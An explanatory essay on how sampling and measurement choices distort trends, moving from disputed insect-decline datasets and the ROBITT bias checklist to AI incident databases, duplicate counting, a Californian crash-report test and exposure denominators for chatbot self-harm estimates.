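In April 2020, Roel van Klink and colleagues published an analysis in *Science* that pooled 166 long-running studies of insect numbers. They estimated that land insects were declining by 9% per decade and freshwater insects were increasing by 11%. Over 30 years, those rates add up to a loss of a quarter on land and a gain of more than a third in fresh water. The loss on land was smaller than earlier studies had suggested, and the freshwater increase suggested that cleaner rivers and lakes were helping. The team later released the data as the InsectChange database.

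Desquilbet, Gaume and colleagues (2020) checked the 166 studies and reported problems in how the team had processed 113 of them. *Science* had already published a correction that October. In *InsectChange*, Gaume and Desquilbet (2024) then compared the corrected database with the original publications and listed 553 problems, which affected 161 of the database's 165 datasets.

The total of 553 faults makes the trend look less reliable than it is. It includes 112 datasets with map coordinates too imprecise for studying local conditions and 51 with poor estimates of nearby cropland. These faults could mislead someone studying why insects declined, but they don't affect whether the data show a decline. The faults most likely to distort a trend are less common. Gaume and Desquilbet found other invertebrates among the insects in 35 datasets, wrong counts in 25, unnoticed changes in sampling effort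 or method in 18, and overlapping data in 13.

Some of these faults are large. In the 2020 version, the team read 81 missing values as counts of 101 insects because the original researchers had coded them as "101". In another dataset, researchers had taken more samples in later years, and the team added up the catches instead of averaging them, so the increase in sampling looked like an increase in insects. BBC Science Focus' *A massive insect study may have made a huge mistake* describes a lake in Kazakhstan where insects seemed to have increased over a century, but invasive mussels made up 95% of the invertebrates in the count.

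Units of measurement caused a less obvious problem. Some datasets gave insects per square metre and others per tenth of a square metre. Van Klink and colleagues added one to each count before taking its logarithm, because zero has no logarithm. Adding one matters more when the numbers are small. A doubling from 10 to 20 insects per square metre raises this logarithm by 0.28. The same doubling measured per tenth of a square metre, from 1 to 2, raises it by only 0.18. The same trend therefore looks 60% steeper when measured per square metre.

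The selection of studies is harder to judge. About three quarters of them came from the United States and Europe, and a single Swedish dataset supplied 43% of the freshwater sites. Of 13 studies of flies and their relatives, nine covered mosquitoes or non-biting midges, which often include invasive or pollution-tolerant species. Gaume and Desquilbet also object that 88 of the 165 datasets came from experiments or from places that had undergone a major disturbance, and that these situations more often favoured increases than decreases. A stream first monitored just before a clean-up will probably gain insects, but it is a poor guide to other streams. In Meng's terms, a site's chance of entering the database is then correlated with its trend.

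van Klink (2026), in a written statement to the news site Retraction Watch, rejected this objection. He put the number of studies in which researchers had changed the environment themselves at perhaps ten. Most of the others, he wrote, covered chance events during monitoring, such as a new road near a site or a mussel invading a lake. Roads and invasions also happen in places that nobody monitors, and a database that excluded them would be biased too. To settle the matter, somebody would have to estimate how common such disturbances are among all streams and fields, and compare that with the database.

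Van Klink's main reply is that in more than five years nobody has shown that other rules for including studies would change the result. His team's 2024 analysis left out the experimental plots and added newer data. It found slightly steeper declines on land, which he attributes mostly to the new data. The finding of a decline on land therefore survives the dispute fairly well, at least in direction.

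The freshwater increase is in doubt. Van Klink's statement gives no new figure for it, and Gaume and Desquilbet have partly met his challenge. In freshwater studies that reported both insects alone and all invertebrates, they compared the two trends and found that using all invertebrates overstated the insect trend. They did not recalculate the worldwide figure because they think the database needs rebuilding first. The true freshwater trend could be a smaller increase, no change or a decrease.

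Van Klink told BBC Science Focus, "There are mistakes in our data". In January 2026 *Science* attached a permanent expression of concern to the 2020 paper, which other publications had by then cited 820 times. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Kicking the can down the road’*, a representative of the journal said the notice should direct readers to the most recent version of the data. Gaume wanted a retraction and called the notice "better than nothing". Van Klink disagreed with the notice.

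### Did German insects recover?

In 2017 Caspar Hallmann and colleagues reported that the weight of flying insects caught in traps in German nature reserves had fallen by more than 75% in 27 years. In *Weather explains the decline and rise of insect biomass over 34 years* (2023), Müller, Hothorn and colleagues reanalysed those catches with weather records and compared them with newer catches up to 2022. They concluded that weather alone explained the decline and that insect biomass had risen again in recent years.

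The evidence for a recovery comes from different places than the evidence for the decline. Hallmann's traps stood in nature reserves, mainly in three federal states. Müller and colleagues' newer samples came from forest research projects, including one on the effects of tree deaths in Bavaria. Hallmann and colleagues replied in *Nature* in March 2025. *Weather not the sole cause of ongoing insect decline*, a summary from a co-author's university, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, explains that some of the newer samples came from artificially created forest niches, which have more insects than other habitats. A trap in such a spot would probably have caught more insects in 1995 too. According to Radboud University's *Nijmegen Ecologists Refute Insect Study in Nature*, the reply also included new data showing no reversal of the decline.

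A better comparison would use the same kind of trap in the same kind of habitat. *No recovery in the biomass of flying insects over the last decade* (Mühlethaler, Köthe and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison, with catches at 21 reserves in 2020 and 2021 as low as those of 2007 to 2016. The reserves were spread across Germany, so this comparison also mixes differences between places with changes over time, though less severely. Four of the paper's six authors also signed the 2025 reply, so the two sources are not independent.

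The catches also varied greatly from one year to the next. Between 2020 and 2021 they rose at eight sites and fell at 13. The largest fall was 42%, and the largest rise was 51%, at a reserve where the use of neighbouring land had changed. With fluctuations this large, a few good years are weak evidence of a recovery even when the traps stay in place.

Whether weather caused the original decline is a separate question. Müller and colleagues found that after accounting for weather, the calendar year had no clear effect (p = 0.12). But this test is biased towards weather as the explanation. If the weather became less suitable for insects while farming became more intensive, either could explain the part of the decline that coincides with both. A model that fits the weather first attributes all of that part to weather.

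Successful predictions for new data would be stronger evidence. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Complex unsuitable weather conditions as a key stressor for insect populations*, Müller repeated that weather alone predicted biomass in independent datasets with "substantial accuracy", but did not mention the 2025 reply. Müller and colleagues had used the forest samples for this check in 2023. If those traps caught more insects because of where they stood, a model based on weather could correctly predict high catches even if good weather did not cause them. Müller also argues that biomass rises and falls at the same time in very different habitats, which local farming would not easily explain.

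Both sides accept that catches fell between 1989 and 2016. The recovery is doubtful because the places sampled changed just when the trend seemed to turn. It is still unclear how much of the decline was due to weather.

### How the choice of model changed a Dutch trend

Even when researchers agree on which records to use, they can disagree about the trend. Carvalheiro and colleagues analysed Dutch bee records and concluded that species loss was slowing, which would suggest that conservation was working. In *Assessing species richness trends*, Tom Van Dooren tested that conclusion with about 242,000 records from 1945 to 2018. Most records until 2000 were specimens in collections, but most since then have been sightings, many of which volunteers submitted through a website.

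Van Dooren estimated the number of species in two ways. One compares the number of species found each year with the number of records. More records reveal more species, but the gain shrinks as fewer remain to be found, so the number found eventually levels off. The level it approaches is an estimate of how many species there are. Van Dooren let that level change over time, either in a straight line or along a more flexible curve.

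The best-fitting model for all 44,355 bumblebee records showed a complicated series of ups and downs. Van Dooren then kept only the 7,087 records from map squares that people had visited in each of the periods 1945–1969, 1970–1993 and 1994–2018, and the best-fitting model became a steady decline. The ups and downs probably came from squares that people had visited in only some of those periods, so the trend from the smaller set of records is more believable.

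For the other wild bees, the preferred trend shape also depended on the subset. It was a steady change for the specimens in collections and a curve for both the full data and the repeatedly visited squares. The size of the decline depended less on the method. With the first method, the estimated number of bumblebee species fell 24%, from 25 in 1946 to 19 in 2018, and the number of other wild bee species fell 8%, from 281 in 1945 to 259 in 2018.

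The second method adapts a technique for counting animals that researchers have marked and released. It treats each species like one marked animal, which people see in some years and miss in others. It then estimates separately how likely a species is to survive and how likely people are to notice it. This gave a clear fall of 19% for bumblebees and an uncertain fall of 6% for other bees.

Van Dooren had sensibly decided to accept a slowdown only if it appeared in the full data and in both subsets, and it did not appear in all three. The claim of a slowdown is therefore unsupported, but this result does not prove that losses continued at the same pace. In simulations, the second method was biased in a way that made a real slowdown hard to detect.

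An earlier version of the Dutch data also contained 150,047 spurious records, probably because of a faulty database query. No statistical model would have corrected for them, and Van Dooren had to redo the analysis.

### ROBITT, a checklist for trend studies

Disputes like these led 13 researchers to write *ROBITT* ("Risk-Of-Bias In studies of Temporal Trends in ecology"), a standard set of questions about bias (Boyd, Powney and colleagues, 2022). They modelled it on the checklists medical researchers use to judge clinical studies.

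ROBITT has 17 questions. Four ask analysts to define the population they want to describe, say what they want to infer about it, explain where the data came from, and list the steps they took to clean them. Another asks how finely they will check for bias. A check by decade, for instance, is little help in judging a claim about single years. The remaining 12 cover geography, environment, the groups of species included, and any other sources of bias, with three on each.

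For geography, environment and species, analysts apply two main tests:

- **Is the coverage representative?** The data should cover the whole area, range of conditions or group of species evenly, and ideally at random.
- **Did the coverage change over time?** The data should come from the same part of that area, range or group throughout the period.

A dataset can be representative without being comparable over time, or the reverse. Researchers who trap insects in the same ten nature reserves for 30 years can learn a great deal about how those reserves changed, but their data don't represent the wider countryside, because reserves are not typical of it. If they move half the traps to farmland after 15 years, they cover the countryside better but can no longer tell a change in insects from a change in location. The German dispute was largely about comparability over time, because the newer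 traps stood in different habitats.

The first test also matters for trends. If insects are recovering in cleaned-up streams and declining elsewhere, a database that always contains too many cleaned-up streams will give the wrong worldwide trend even though its coverage never changes. This is the critics' main objection to the choice of sites in InsectChange.

Boyd and colleagues show how to apply the tests with records of hummingbirds in Ecuador and Colombia from 1950 to 2019. They divide the map into squares and the period into decades, then count the decades in which each square has any records. They also measure how far the locations in each decade depart from a random scatter. Both checks can reveal shifts in coverage, but a map alone cannot show whether an empty square lacks birds or birdwatchers. For that, Boyd and colleagues recommend asking experts and consulting regional species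 lists. (An analyst could ask the same questions of an AI incident database, with countries, languages and kinds of harm in place of habitats and species.)

ROBITT includes a question about what analysts will do about any bias they find. They can remove some of the records, as Van Dooren did, or try to model the bias. They can also make a narrower claim, for example about western Europe instead of the world, and Boyd and colleagues expect many studies will need to do this. The checklist cannot supply a corrected trend, and Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that analysts usually cannot measure the exact bias without a random sample for comparison. They advise analysts who cannot judge whether their data are representative to describe only the records they have, and to make that clear in the title and abstract.

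## What counts as an AI incident and which incidents get recorded

AI incident databases are non-probability samples, and an event's chance of being recorded varies enormously by type of harm.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it becomes an entry in a public database. The table below applies them to three cases. The first is a real case from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. In the second, a biased hiring program rejects a job applicant. The third is Mengesha and colleagues' example of a harm likely to go unrecorded, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. The percentages are hypothetical,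 and each applies only to cases that passed the filters above it.

| Filter | What has to happen | Student | Applicant | Borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| Recording | Someone makes a record and it survives | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 90% | 30% | 10% |
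| Capture | The database picks up the report | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| **All six** | | **59%** | **1.9%** | **0.02%** |

The bottom row is the recording probability in the count equation, and the "recording" filter is only one part of that probability. If 100 students and 100,000 borrowers suffered these harms in a year, the database would gain 59 entries about students and 19 about borrowers. A reader would think wrongful detention was the more common problem, although a thousand times as many borrowers were harmed.

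Small changes across the filters can also combine to create a false trend. If each of the six filters goes from passing 50% of the harms that reach it to passing 60%, the share that passes all six rises from 1.6% to 4.7%. The count would almost triple with no change in harm, and the improvement at any single filter would be easy to miss.

Nobody has measured the real percentages, but there is some evidence about individual filters. Companies disclose very little. Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have marked incidents that a developer or user of the system publicly acknowledged. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found such an acknowledgment in only 5.8% of new incidents, so the database depends almost entirely on outsiders.

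Incidents are easier to attribute to a company when its product is famous. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The study excluded OpenAI because it is a private company, but OpenAI appears in more incidents than any included company except Alphabet. Part of OpenAI's count reflects how widely ChatGPT is used, with hundreds of millions of users, but the incident records cannot show how much.

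Which incidents get recorded depends on a few people. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted almost half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024, and that one editor, Daniel Atherton, had submitted 23%. The eight news sites behind the most reports, led by the *Guardian*, all publish mainly in English. By 2026 the database had 123 named contributors, most of whom, according to Mengesha and colleagues, send in articles they happen to read. If one busy editor took a year off, the count could fall noticeably, although other people would probably submit some of the same cases.

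### Reports, incidents, variants and victims

People who agree on what happened can still count it differently, depending on whether they count reports or incidents. In the AI Incident Database, a *report* is usually a news article, and an *incident* is an event that one or more reports describe. In March 2025 the database held 4,743 reports about 962 incidents, and Richards and colleagues found that the number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58. A trend in reports therefore largely reflects press interest.

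AI systems also repeat their failures, so a translation program that gives one user an offensive result will probably give it to others. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the term *variant* for an incident that shares the causes and AI system of a known incident and produces similar harms. They expected generative AI to make the database's growth curve "soon become vertical". If editors file repeats as variants, the incident count can stay flat while harm grows, but if they file each repeat as a new incident, one flaw in a popular chatbot could produce more entries than everything else in the database.

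They also separated incidents from *issues*, which are risks that have not yet led to a known harm. For example, researchers showed that small changes to a street sign could fool an image-recognition program. That finding is an issue, and it would become an incident if a car misread an altered sign and nearly hit someone.

Other cases have no obvious unit to count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials falsely accuse families of fraud. Many of their children went into foster care. An editor could record the whole scandal as one incident or record a separate incident for each family. The year is also uncertain, because it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm to the families had no clear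 end date. Disinformation campaigns are similarly hard to count. A Russian deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has its own entry, while other fakes are grouped under a single entry for a whole campaign.

Counting victims would give a better idea of the total harm, but news articles often don't say how many there were. At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* codes this as one case, regardless of how many girls the students targeted.

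### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms, even if unproven. It also accepts near misses, which the OECD treats as hazards. Self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights without hitting anyone therefore count as an incident in the AI Incident Database but would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The OECD's definition of an incident includes breaches of labour and intellectual property law, so a dispute over a model's training images can qualify.

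The two databases also find their material differently. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger one classifies each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, then does the same for each article in the event. The event gets the most common label among its articles. The methodology puts the yield at around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and around 30 in another, without explaining the difference.

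This system can record the same incident more than once. Software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. A language model then compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, which should catch some of the duplicates. A death linked to a chatbot can make news again when the family sues, a judge rules and the company settles, so one death may become several incidents. The number of duplicates per death probably grows as older cases reach court, which would make harm appear to rise. Editors at the AI Incident Database merge such articles by hand.

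The OECD monitor also has a *series break*, a point where the definition or method changed, so that values before and after are not comparable. In November 2024 it switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models. The OECD is relabelling the older material to make the series consistent. Until it finishes, any comparison of 2023 with 2025 will partly reflect the change in software.

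Duplicates don't fully explain why the OECD monitor is so much larger. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* counted 1,331 incidents involving children after removing duplicates, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database, and the rest from AIAAIC, a third public collection. Automated searching in many languages evidently finds events that volunteers miss. It is less clear how to classify those events. When two members of the research team independently coded 150 of the incidents, their agreement on the type of harm scored 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions.

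*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts material from the OECD's monitor into 14 themes and describes how each theme's share of media coverage changes, not its share of harm. A theme's share can fall even as its coverage grows. If total coverage doubles, a theme that falls from 20% to 15% of it still gets 50% more coverage than before.

### How two entries became thousands of harms

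Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to find matching entries and, in the AI Incident Database, to estimate how many harms each entry described. The apparent increase depended almost entirely on what they counted.

| What the analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
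|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| AI Incident Database: estimated harms | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000–55,000 |
| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | × 10 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 described something that happened to a particular person. Three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave dangerous answers. The other three were composite stories, which describe a pattern instead of a single event, and two of these accounted for nearly all of the estimated harms. One of those two covered a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Those users may well have received a good answer. Under the researchers' own question, they count as exposure, so the language model appears to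 have counted opportunities for harm as harms.

The number of OECD entries fell even more, from 77 to three, once the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates. An analyst using the raw entries would have reported a tenfold rise.

After cleaning, both databases show a threefold rise, but the numbers are tiny. If such cases were equally likely in both years, a split at least as uneven as two and six would happen 29% of the time. The databases also share many news sources, so their agreement adds little evidence. Mengesha and colleagues used company data and also estimated a rise, by a factor of 1.7. The harm therefore probably grew, but the database entries can't be used to determine how fast.

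### The test against Californian crash reports

Analysts can rarely check a news-based count against a fuller record. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because every company testing them on public roads there must report each collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham, Chen and colleagues, uses these reports to test the AI Incident Database. Sean McGregor, who founded the database, co-wrote the paper, so the unfavourable result does not come from a rival.

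From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Articles often appear some time after a crash, but allowing for a delay raised the correlation only to 0.199, at a lag of two months. No lag of up to six months gave a statistically significant result.

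Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month of each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa (κ) expresses how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most by which it could:

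**κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The clearest example is Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collision reports in California fell from six to eight a month to almost none. But the AI Incident Database recorded more self-driving incidents on average in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase was small enough to be chance, but the database showed no drop when a large fleet left the road.

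Weighting incidents by severity would not obviously help. Abraham and colleagues used severity scores that rate none of the 75 self-driving incidents since 2014 as severe, although these incidents include a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and an Uber test car's fatal collision with a pedestrian in 2018. The scores measure impact on national security, which has little to do with how badly a crash injures people.

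### Does the finding hold?

Four features of the test make the database look worse than it may be.

Small numbers would weaken the correlation even if the database had no bias. It contains roughly one incident for every 11 or 12 Californian collisions. If editors had recorded a random 9% of those collisions, and the Californian total typically varied by about five from month to month, the expected correlation would be only 0.4 to 0.5, because whether a given month had no entries or two would depend on chance. That range is a fairer standard than 1. The measured correlation has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.3, so it is lower than sparse data alone would explain, but not by much.

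The phases also could not have matched in 46 of the 85 months that Abraham and colleagues compared, because months without any incidents get their own phase, "no evidenced occurrence", which the Californian series never enters. In the other 39 months the phases matched 13 times, or 33%, against about 21% expected by chance if each Californian phase was as common in those months as in the 46. That gives a κ of about 0.15, which is higher than 0.062 but still poor.

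The two series also cover different events. The incident count includes Tesla cars, whose drivers are supposed to supervise them, and events outside California. One entry, from May 2021, concerns allegedly misleading claims about Tesla's software rather than a crash. Abraham and colleagues removed the Tesla cases only later, when they turned to expert judgement. The counts would have differed even if journalists had reported every crash, so the test is a poor measure of how many crashes the news misses. It is still a good reason not to treat the database's self-driving category as a measure of how often self-driving cars crash.

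The period from January 2019 to February 2025 contains 74 months, not the 85 that the paper gives. The paper's analysis of Cruise may explain the difference. It numbers October 2023 as month 57, which fits a series that starts in January 2019 at month zero, and an 85-month series with that start would run to January 2026. If the 11 months after the incident data end were entered as zeros, they lowered both the phase agreement and the correlation. The effect on the phase agreement would be slight, since leaving out 11 months without a match raises it to 17.6% and κ to about 0.07. The effect on the correlation could be larger, but measuring it would require rerunning the analysis.

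Together these problems cast more doubt on the two headline numbers than on the conclusion. Even if the correlation were 0.3, the database would explain less than a tenth of the monthly variation in crashes, so its monthly ups and downs are not a usable signal. Yearly totals might do better, because much of the random noise would average out over a year, but six years are too few to tell.

### Expert judgement in place of a formula

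Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can assess incident risk where a formula fails. They read the database's entries as an expert panel might, leaving out Tesla and concentrating on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of crashes mostly reflect changes in miles driven. They inferred three turning points from the entries: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, an injury crash in June 2022 that signalled Cruise's expansion, and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They concluded that such a reader can make "grounded declarations of incident risk".

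One advantage of the method is that someone who reads that Cruise has stopped driving knows that crashes will fall, whatever happens to the number of entries. But the demonstration is a weak test, partly because the experts were the researchers themselves, who had already analysed the Californian data. A statistical search of those data had found five dates at which the number of collisions shifted: April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. The expert reading came within six months of two of these and missed the other three. The turning point in 2016 came too early to check. The two matches could easily be due to chance, since a date picked at random from the period has a 76% chance of falling within six months of one of the five, and two random dates would both do so 57% of the time.

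If the experts assume that the cars are not getting more dangerous per mile, they also cannot find out whether the danger is rising, which is what people most want to know. Abraham and colleagues accept that their reading identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. A fairer test would be to give the entries to specialists who had not seen the crash reports, have them write down their dates, and then compare those dates with the Californian record.

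Such a test is worth running because these judgements already reach the public. In 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

### Two ROBITT questions for a news-based series

The first item on the checklist by Boyd and colleagues is whether the data cover the whole population evenly. A news-based series of AI incidents fails this test because it overrepresents sudden, dramatic harms, famous companies and events in English-speaking countries. The OECD's automated search reduces the language bias, but it still finds only what news outlets publish.

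Second, the data very probably do not come from the same part of that population throughout. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify every entry in the AI Incident Database. It shows that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by an AI system's lack of ability or reliability fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents.

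Some of this shift must be real, since convincing voice clones were much harder to make in 2021. But the entries alone don't show whether the share of reliability failures fell because AI systems became more reliable, because misuse grew faster, or because journalists lost interest in chatbots that get facts wrong. According to Trout and colleagues, growing public attention brings in more reports, but individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine.

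Boyd and colleagues allow analysts in this position to change the question to suit the data. A news-based series cannot support the claim that AI harm is rising, but analysts may be able to support a narrower claim, such as one about the number of deaths that US lawsuits attribute to a chatbot. Each case names a product and a victim and leaves a court record, so an analyst could remove duplicates and composite stories with some confidence. The count would still depend on how many families sue, which may rise after the first settlements even if the number of deaths does not.

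## Dividing harm by use

Even a cleaned count of deaths that lawsuits attribute to chatbots would tend to grow as more people use them. Analysts divide harm by use to correct for this. But "use" can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure can determine whether the rate rises or falls. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems after their release, therefore treats exposure as part of the evaluation rather than a correction to add afterwards.

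### Three denominators for one hospital

Santoro describes three possible denominators for AI in medicine:

- **Model outputs.** These are all the predictions, risk scores and alerts that the software produces, including those no clinician sees. A single hospital stay can generate hundreds.
- **AI-assisted decisions.** These are the occasions when the software makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Most electronic health records do not flag them, though better logging could fix that.
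- **Patient encounters.** These are all the visits or stays in which AI was active in any way. Hospitals can estimate this number most easily, but it gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one.

Suppose a hospital extends its AI software to more wards and also sets it to recalculate every patient's risk score more often. Clinicians rarely act on the extra scores. The numbers in this example are invented.

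| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Model outputs | 1 million | 4 million | × 4 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 60,000 | × 1.2 |
| Patient encounters with AI | 20,000 | 30,000 | × 1.5 |
| Harm per million outputs | 100 | 37.5 | −62.5% |
| Harm per 10,000 decisions | 20 | 25 | +25% |
| Harm per 10,000 encounters | 50 | 50 | none |

A rate falls whenever its denominator grows faster than the harm. Anyone who knows that harm grew 1.5-fold can therefore make the rate fall or rise by choosing a denominator that grew by more or less than that. Here the rate per output is the least informative, because recalculating a score more often adds outputs without giving the software many more chances to affect treatment. The rate per decision is useful for learning whether the software's advice misleads clinicians. A patient would probably care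 more about the rate per encounter. None of the three rates can show that AI caused the harm. Santoro notes that showing this would require a comparison with unassisted care.

Real denominators can diverge just as widely. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of US jurisdictions whose police use facial recognition grew from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, while police searches on one commercial service doubled. If total searches also doubled and wrongful arrests rose by 50%, wrongful arrests would have risen per police force using facial recognition but fallen per search.

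Some denominators are easy to find but can hardly change. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That share can hardly grow, so the number of discrimination cases per adopting company would simply rise and fall with the number of cases. A better denominator would be the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes, but nobody knows that number. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem with deepfake investment scams. About 249 million American adults use the internet, a number that has been stable since 2023, but the researchers could not find out how many of them had been targeted.

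### A fixed form for the question

To make analysts state such choices openly, Mengesha and colleagues ask them to begin with a "monitoring question" in four parts: subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" In their study of chatbots and self-harm, the parts are:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots
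- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages those thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year

The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm. Under this wording, a conversation that ended in a death counts the same as one in which the chatbot gave a single careless reply. An analyst who cared mainly about deaths would need a different question and might get a different trend.

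The analyst next estimates harm and exposure in two periods. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as the crash reports that driverless-car companies must file. In Tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources. In Tier 3, experts give a plausible range. In Tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate, because the experts cannot agree or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. Mengesha and colleagues gave no estimate for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, partly because failed attacks go unreported. Confidence in the final result can be no higher than confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

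The directions of exposure and harm per exposure then place the case on a grid:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: urgent attention |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue the strategy | Concentrating: targeted measures |

A case is "unclassifiable" if either trend is too uncertain or too flat to call. Total harm equals exposure multiplied by the rate, so it always rises in an escalating case and falls in a receding one. In the other two classifiable types, it can rise or fall. The name "mitigating" could therefore easily mislead readers into thinking that the problem is shrinking.

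### The self-harm estimate, step by step

No public source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed 18% were in the United States, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the figures up to include other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

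To find the relevant conversations, they used a figure from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to every week and every chatbot to estimate exposure. (Strictly, this counts the weeks in which a user had at least one such conversation, so a person in crisis for ten weeks counts ten times.)

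The last input is the share of bad responses, which Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's tests of successive models. They assumed 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model), and 8% from October (after OpenAI updated GPT-5).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
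| Harmful conversations (total harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The paper prints the last ratio upside down, as 3/1.7, but its conclusion is right. The case is mitigating because exposure rose and the rate fell.

Mengesha and colleagues then gave each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. They chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, simulated many possible values, and reported weights of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

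The method derives these weights by adjusting the shares of simulated runs. Under the paper's formulas, exposure rose and the rate fell in about 82% of runs, both rose in 14%, and a trend was too flat to classify in 4%. The method measures confidence in the direction of the rate by subtracting the 14% from the 82%, which gives 69% when calculated from unrounded figures. It divides that 69% between mitigating and escalating in proportion to the runs and labels the rest unclassifiable. The resulting 58.6% for mitigating is deliberately cautious, and the paper's assumptions imply a higher probability that the rate fell.

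The weights also depend heavily on the uncertainty factors, which the paper calls "roughly estimated". In its driverless-car study, the rate fell by almost the same proportion, but the mitigating weight was 91%, mainly because official crash reports justified an uncertainty factor of 1.1 for harm instead of 2.

### Which assumptions the result depends on

The most obvious weakness hardly affects the rate. Mengesha and colleagues take the 0.15% share from a single announcement in October 2025 and apply it to two whole years, but the share multiplies both the harmful conversations and the relevant ones, so it cancels out. The rate is therefore the average share of bad responses, which was 60% by assumption in 2024 and works out at 33% for 2025.

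The share affects the totals. If it had been 0.25% in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025, harmful conversations would not have increased. If it had been above 0.45% in 2024, exposure would have shrunk and the case would be receding. A fall that steep seems unlikely, but the share probably changed, because people now use ChatGPT differently. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from OpenAI's data that practical advice has become the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. If people who ask for advice are more likely to mention distress, the share was lower in 2024 than in 2025, and total harm grew faster than the estimate.

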